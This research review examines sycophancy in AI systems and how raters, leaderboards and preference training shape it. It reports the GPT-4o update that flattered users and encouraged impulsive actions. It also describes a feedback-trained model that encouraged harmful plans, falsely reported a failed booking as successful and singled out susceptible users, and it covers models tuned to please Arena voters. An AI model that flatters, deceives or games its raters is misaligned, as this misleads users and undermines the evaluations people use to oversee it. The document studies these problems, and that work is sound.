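### Endorsement that lay readers miss

In a supportive reply, taking sides can be harder to notice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. With a clinical psychologist, the researchers wrote a rubric of nine behaviors in three groups:

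- *Soothe* means comforting the person, for example by calling their feelings understandable.
- *Reframe* means offering another way to see the situation.
- *Endorse* means agreeing with the person's account of what caused the problem or who behaved badly, or intensifying the emotion.

Two model judges applied the rubric to almost 9,000 replies. The friend and the therapist were both more soothing than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite.

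The researchers then recruited 94 American adults as lay raters. Each read one post and its three replies, applied a simplified rubric, and rated how helpful and desirable each reply was. Two raters from a university counseling program independently coded 60 of the replies and agreed on 30 instances of endorsing behavior. The majority of lay raters identified 18 of these, or 60%. With so few instances, the true figure could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

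The lay raters also found the three styles about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the default averaged 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. A developer who relied on these ratings would have had no reason to notice that the friend style endorsed more.

The model judges came closer to the trained raters. Most figures below are a form of κ that counts large disagreements more heavily, and the last row uses a similar measure.

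| Judges compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Each model judge and the trained raters' average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Lay average and the trained raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The models didn't outperform the trained raters on endorsement. The models' 0.63 is higher than the raters' 0.40, but an average of two people's scores is easier to match than either person's. The 0.40 also means that the raters often disagreed about what counted as endorsement, and the 60% excludes the cases on which they disagreed.

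The lay raters may have missed some cases because only about three of them rated each reply. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an agreement of 0.08 between two raters implies a consistency of about 0.21 for a panel of three and 0.47 for a panel of ten, so a larger lay panel might catch more. Lay readers can recognize heavier flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters who were asked directly scored highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones.

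Despite the paper's title, the users who wrote the Reddit posts took no part in the experiment. It shows what an ordinary panel of lay raters misses, and the posters might have noticed more or less. A developer worried about requester bias can't assume that independent readers will solve the problem. These raters had no stake in the quarrels and a rubric describing what to look for, but still missed many clear cases.

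Finding that a reply endorses the requester also doesn't show that it does harm. Chi and colleagues point out that agreement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly, and they didn't measure what happened to anyone afterward. A trained reader or a model with the rubric can identify when a reply takes the requester's side, but can't determine whether it should.

### Community verdicts on personal conflicts

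*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests that partly relies on verdicts from the forum r/AmITheAsshole as an outside standard of who was right. The tests include 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault and 2,000 whose writers it had not. The top comment counted as the forum's verdict. Across eight models, the responses cleared the writer in 42% of the cases where the forum had found the writer at fault.

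Here the outsiders seem to correct the requester's bias, because they have no reason to spare the writer's feelings. But a model can score well on this measure just by blaming people more often. Gemini 1.5 Flash excused only 18% of the writers the forum had blamed, the lowest rate of the eight models, but it also blamed 47% of those the forum had cleared. When asked for direct, critical advice, one of the Llama models excused 8% of the writers at fault instead of 34%, but wrongly blamed 77% of the others instead of 38%.

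The verdicts also have limits, because forum members read one person's account and know nothing else about the relationship. The ELEPHANT researchers call Reddit an imperfect proxy whose users may have particular views. They cite earlier work showing that the forum finds people not at fault disproportionately often, as well as critics who think it is too harsh.

A more basic problem is that the forum's members decide who was at fault, while a judge of benefit has to decide which reply would help the person asking. Someone who behaved badly may already know it and need help with what to say next. A correct verdict can also be so harshly worded that the person asking ignores it. Strangers may not share her values either, and those values matter on Railton's account of a person's good.

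Another ELEPHANT test presents the same conflict twice, once from each party's side, and records how often a model tells both that they are not at fault. This test doesn't need the forum's verdict as an answer key. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 such pairs. Siding with both parties is good evidence that a model agrees with whoever is speaking, although sometimes neither person is at fault. The test doesn't show which reply would help either of them.

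ELEPHANT is more useful for learning what people prefer in a reply. The researchers applied its measures to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets of preferences, including PRISM. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more hedged, indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions uncritically. So people seem to have favored a comforting manner more than agreement in substance, though the two can be hard to separate in practice.

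### Feelings that outsiders misread

Outsiders have more trouble telling how the requester feels. To study this, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 people chat with customer service about problems with airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecom companies. Human operators wrote the replies, which participants believed were automated, and tried to steer each conversation toward a good, neutral or bad ending. This produced 2,148 conversations, about twelve per person.

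After their first conversation, participants reviewed it and labeled their own emotions. Outside annotators also labeled emotions, and the two sets of labels often differed. They matched best for neutral messages, gratitude and anger. Customers tend to express gratitude by thanking the agent and anger by complaining, but disappointment or confusion may show less in a polite message.

The annotators agreed moderately about which emotions were present and whether they were pleasant, but as with any panel, that doesn't show they were right about the customer. The self-reports are imperfect too. Participants labeled their feelings afterward, they were acting out scenarios instead of trying to recover their own money, and Labat and colleagues had self-reports for only one conversation in twelve. Still, a customer who was disappointed and didn't say so knows something that annotators can't learn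 from reading the conversation.

This matters for supportive replies because they are partly meant to change how someone feels. In the customer-service conversations, apologies and empathy often left customers annoyed or still wanting something, perhaps because operators used them when they had no solution to offer. An outsider who sees a sympathetic reply followed by "ok, thanks" could easily conclude that the reply had worked. The requester who asked about the quarrel may be wrong about whether the reply was good advice, but she knows better than a panel whether it made her feel less alone.

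## What happened when deployed systems were tuned to users or to raters

Developers can collect reactions from huge numbers of requesters through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these reactions more influence over ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because the chatbot flattered people.

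### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with an update to GPT‑4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. GPT‑4o wrote replies, several reward signals scored them, and the training made high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

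Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of the ones it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the model. But some of the company's expert testers, who had spent time talking to it, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

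The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to users' long-term satisfaction.

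In this case, the outsiders' doubts were a better warning than the users' approval. But the testers had not identified the problem as flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. This update also changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal.

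The people who complained after the launch were also users, so the disagreement may have been partly between quick reactions and longer experience. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who preferred the other chatbots to give the most useful advice as their reason. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), only about 10% of the user discussions expressed positive feelings about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behavior, though people who discuss a problem online aren't typical users.

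### Sites where requesters vote

Public voting sites also rely on requesters' reactions. The best known is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which supplied some of the choices in the earlier tests of stand-ins. Its voters are requesters, since they judge replies to their own messages, but the site combines their votes into one score per model. On its scale, the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

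chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them. A high score shows that many requesters liked a model's replies to their own messages, but it doesn't show which model a particular requester would prefer or whether the replies benefited anyone.

Votes also depend on presentation. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists. Later versions also adjust for emojis and tone. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the weight on length was 0.24, more than five times the weight on any other feature, and emojis had almost no effect.

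Tone still made some difference. Arena reports that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so the very positive replies may have won partly because they were longer or better. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

A cheerful reply can still disagree with the user, so tone isn't a measure of flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured agreement more directly by having a model grade how far replies validated the user's claims. They then compared preferred replies with rejected ones in three collections of human choices. Arena's voters made the choices in one collection. In another, crowd workers chose as if they had written the requests. The third aimed to capture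 diverse values and used annotators from five countries.

| | Arena voters | Crowd workers | Annotators in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 28.4% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 51.8% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 19.8% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less agreeable, in points | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
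| Gap when the stakes were high | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

Overall, the requesters on Arena favored agreement no more than the crowd workers did, and much of the preference was harmless because agreeing with a correct claim is appropriate. But the requesters favored agreement much more strongly when their moral claim was wrong or the stakes were high, as in a quarrel with an old friend. The collections contain different requests and replies, so the difference may not come from who was judging.

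Arena's visitors may also be testing models instead of asking for something they need. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that collects comparisons during users' own chats and adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

### Models tuned for the votes

A high rank on Arena is good publicity, so developers have a reason to tune models for its voters. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled replies. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model "to optimize for human preference". Arena later ranked the public version well behind the leading models,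 according to AI News' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*. The experimental version also dropped in rank when Arena adjusted for style and tone.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 models on the site before releasing Llama 4. They argued that developers gain an unfair advantage by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the site.

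Part of that advantage is luck, since the highest of many scores is usually too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena replied, correctly, that this difference was within the normal margin of error, but a developer can exploit such errors by publishing only the best result. Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an equal model. It said the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive.

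New votes would not remove an advantage that comes from fitting voters' tastes, because new voters probably share those tastes. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change.

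The site's operators also told The Decoder that helping models fit the preferences of millions of people is "a positive thing". That is reasonable if the aim is replies that the average voter likes. As of September 2025, the site still lets developers test several versions privately, but it marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release (LMArena, 2025).

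### A ranking by professional writers

Surge AI, which sells human ratings to AI developers, hires experts to judge the texts in Hemingway-bench, its ranking of AI writing. Screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other professionals made more than 5,000 comparisons without knowing which model had written which text. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places, though none is now among the newest models. Surge AI argues that visitors to voting sites often decide within seconds and reward polish, while its judges notice errors such as a character falling out of a chair that was never in the scene.

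The writers judged texts written for other people. In one example, a distraught mother wanted a text message to send to her partner. The expert preferred a clear, firm message without insults to a formal, insulting one. That message may well serve her better, but the expert's preference doesn't show which one she would have liked that evening.

Surge AI doesn't report how often its writers agreed with one another. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that an evaluation should preserve both agreement and disagreement among creative professionals, which a single ranking can't do.

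### The incentive argument for a panel

Even if a panel knows less about the requester's taste than she does, there is an argument for training a system on the panel's verdicts:

1. Training makes a system more likely to produce whatever raises its score.
2. If the score is the requester's own reaction, a reply can raise it by suiting her better or by making her judge more generously, for example by telling her that the friend is childish.
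3. If the score comes from a panel, the requester's mood after reading the reply has no effect on it.
4. A change that works only by moving the requester therefore earns nothing, and training won't make it more common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for how training on a reward changes any behavior, under idealized conditions. For flattery, it is:

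change in the share of flattering replies = Cov(F, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

Here F is 1 for a flattering reply and 0 for any other, r is the reward, and β is how strongly training favors high rewards. The covariance and the average (E) are over the replies the model would have written before training. Suppose half of its replies to the message about the quarrel flatter the requester, and she scores those one point higher than the rest. With β = 1, training raises their share from 50% to 73%. If a panel gives both kinds of reply the same score, the share stays at 50%.

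Older experimental evidence supports the second step. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It learned to encourage users' harmful plans and to tell people that a failed booking had succeeded. Even when only 2% of users responded well to such encouragement, the model learned to identify them and behaved normally with the others. The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward this behavior, so the experiment shows that training can produce it but doesn't measure how often that happens with real users.

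A direct test of the whole argument would train one model on requesters' verdicts and another on a panel's verdicts on the same replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the first would be more sycophantic, because people who express a mistaken belief in a request may favor replies that share it. They didn't test this, and no such comparison seems to have been published.

### When the panel likes the same flattery

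The argument fails if the panel also rewards flattery. The crowd workers in the table above usually favored the more agreeable of two replies, and lay raters in an earlier experiment often failed to notice when a reply took the user's side. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also examined public reward models. On 30–40% of questions containing a user's mistake, these models gave higher average scores to replies that agreed with the mistake than to replies that corrected it. When the researchers generated more drafts and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the mistake increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

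A larger panel won't remove a bias its members share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions could cause such a bias.

Instructions can lead model judges to reward flattery, even though the judges have no feelings to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded replies that validated the user's views. The researchers then chose 20 values likely to cause this problem and trained a small model on each set of rules. On average, these models wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rules that favored the opposite values. With 20 randomly chosen values, wrongful agreement rose for some and fell for others.

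Changing the judge may also leave most of the flattery in place. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example replies, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Conlon and Schwardmann found no substantial trend toward more sycophantic models over time.

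These results don't rule out a larger effect in a system like ChatGPT, whose reward signals included its own users' reactions. The way researchers measure sycophancy matters too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) criticizes tests that count how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees, because the count also depends on how firmly the model held its original answer.

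### When the system learns the panel's taste

A system trained on a panel's scores could stop flattering the requester and learn to please the panel, whose taste may differ from hers.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in word choice. They compared a Llama model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, which included learning from human preferences. In scientific abstracts, its use of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 times per million words. The researchers then recruited participants from Africa and Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, and showed them pairs of abstracts in which one used more of the words that had become common after training. In 4,039 judgments, participants preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

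Training can magnify this slight preference. If half of a model's texts used the preferred style, the formula above implies that their share would rise to about 72% with β = 10. Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on their participants' choices, so they haven't shown that such preferences caused the overuse. Still, their results and the Arena dispute both suggest that a system can learn the habits its judges reward. A wedding speech full of those habits might please the panel without sounding like the requester.

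In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) also objects to pooling preferences and argues for training on each person's own preferences instead. But that could bring back the requester's bias.

### When the judge copies the requester's bias

A reply can't improve a persona-conditioned judge's mood, but an accurate judge will still reproduce the requester's bias. If she has usually rewarded replies that took her side, a writing system trained on the judge's scores will learn to take her side, even though she never sees the drafts. She might eventually tire of the flattery, as some ChatGPT users did, but a judge based on her old reactions would keep rewarding it.

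No training study seems to measure this effect. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one user's feedback could amplify that user's more extreme preferences, but presents this as a risk, not a finding. In *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), personalization lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, a different kind of harm.

The closest evidence concerns models that write replies rather than judge them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users. When a matching user profile came directly before a message, the models wrongly agreed with the user 7 percentage points more often on average, and someone else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles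 to more agreement, although information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1.

Gârbacea considers such risks manageable if personalization stays within shared safety limits, and *One Adapts to Any* suggests adding a common safety model to filter what the personal judge rewards. Williams and colleagues tried a similar filter in the older experiment with simulated users, using model judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. Harmful behavior decreased in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler ways to manipulate users.
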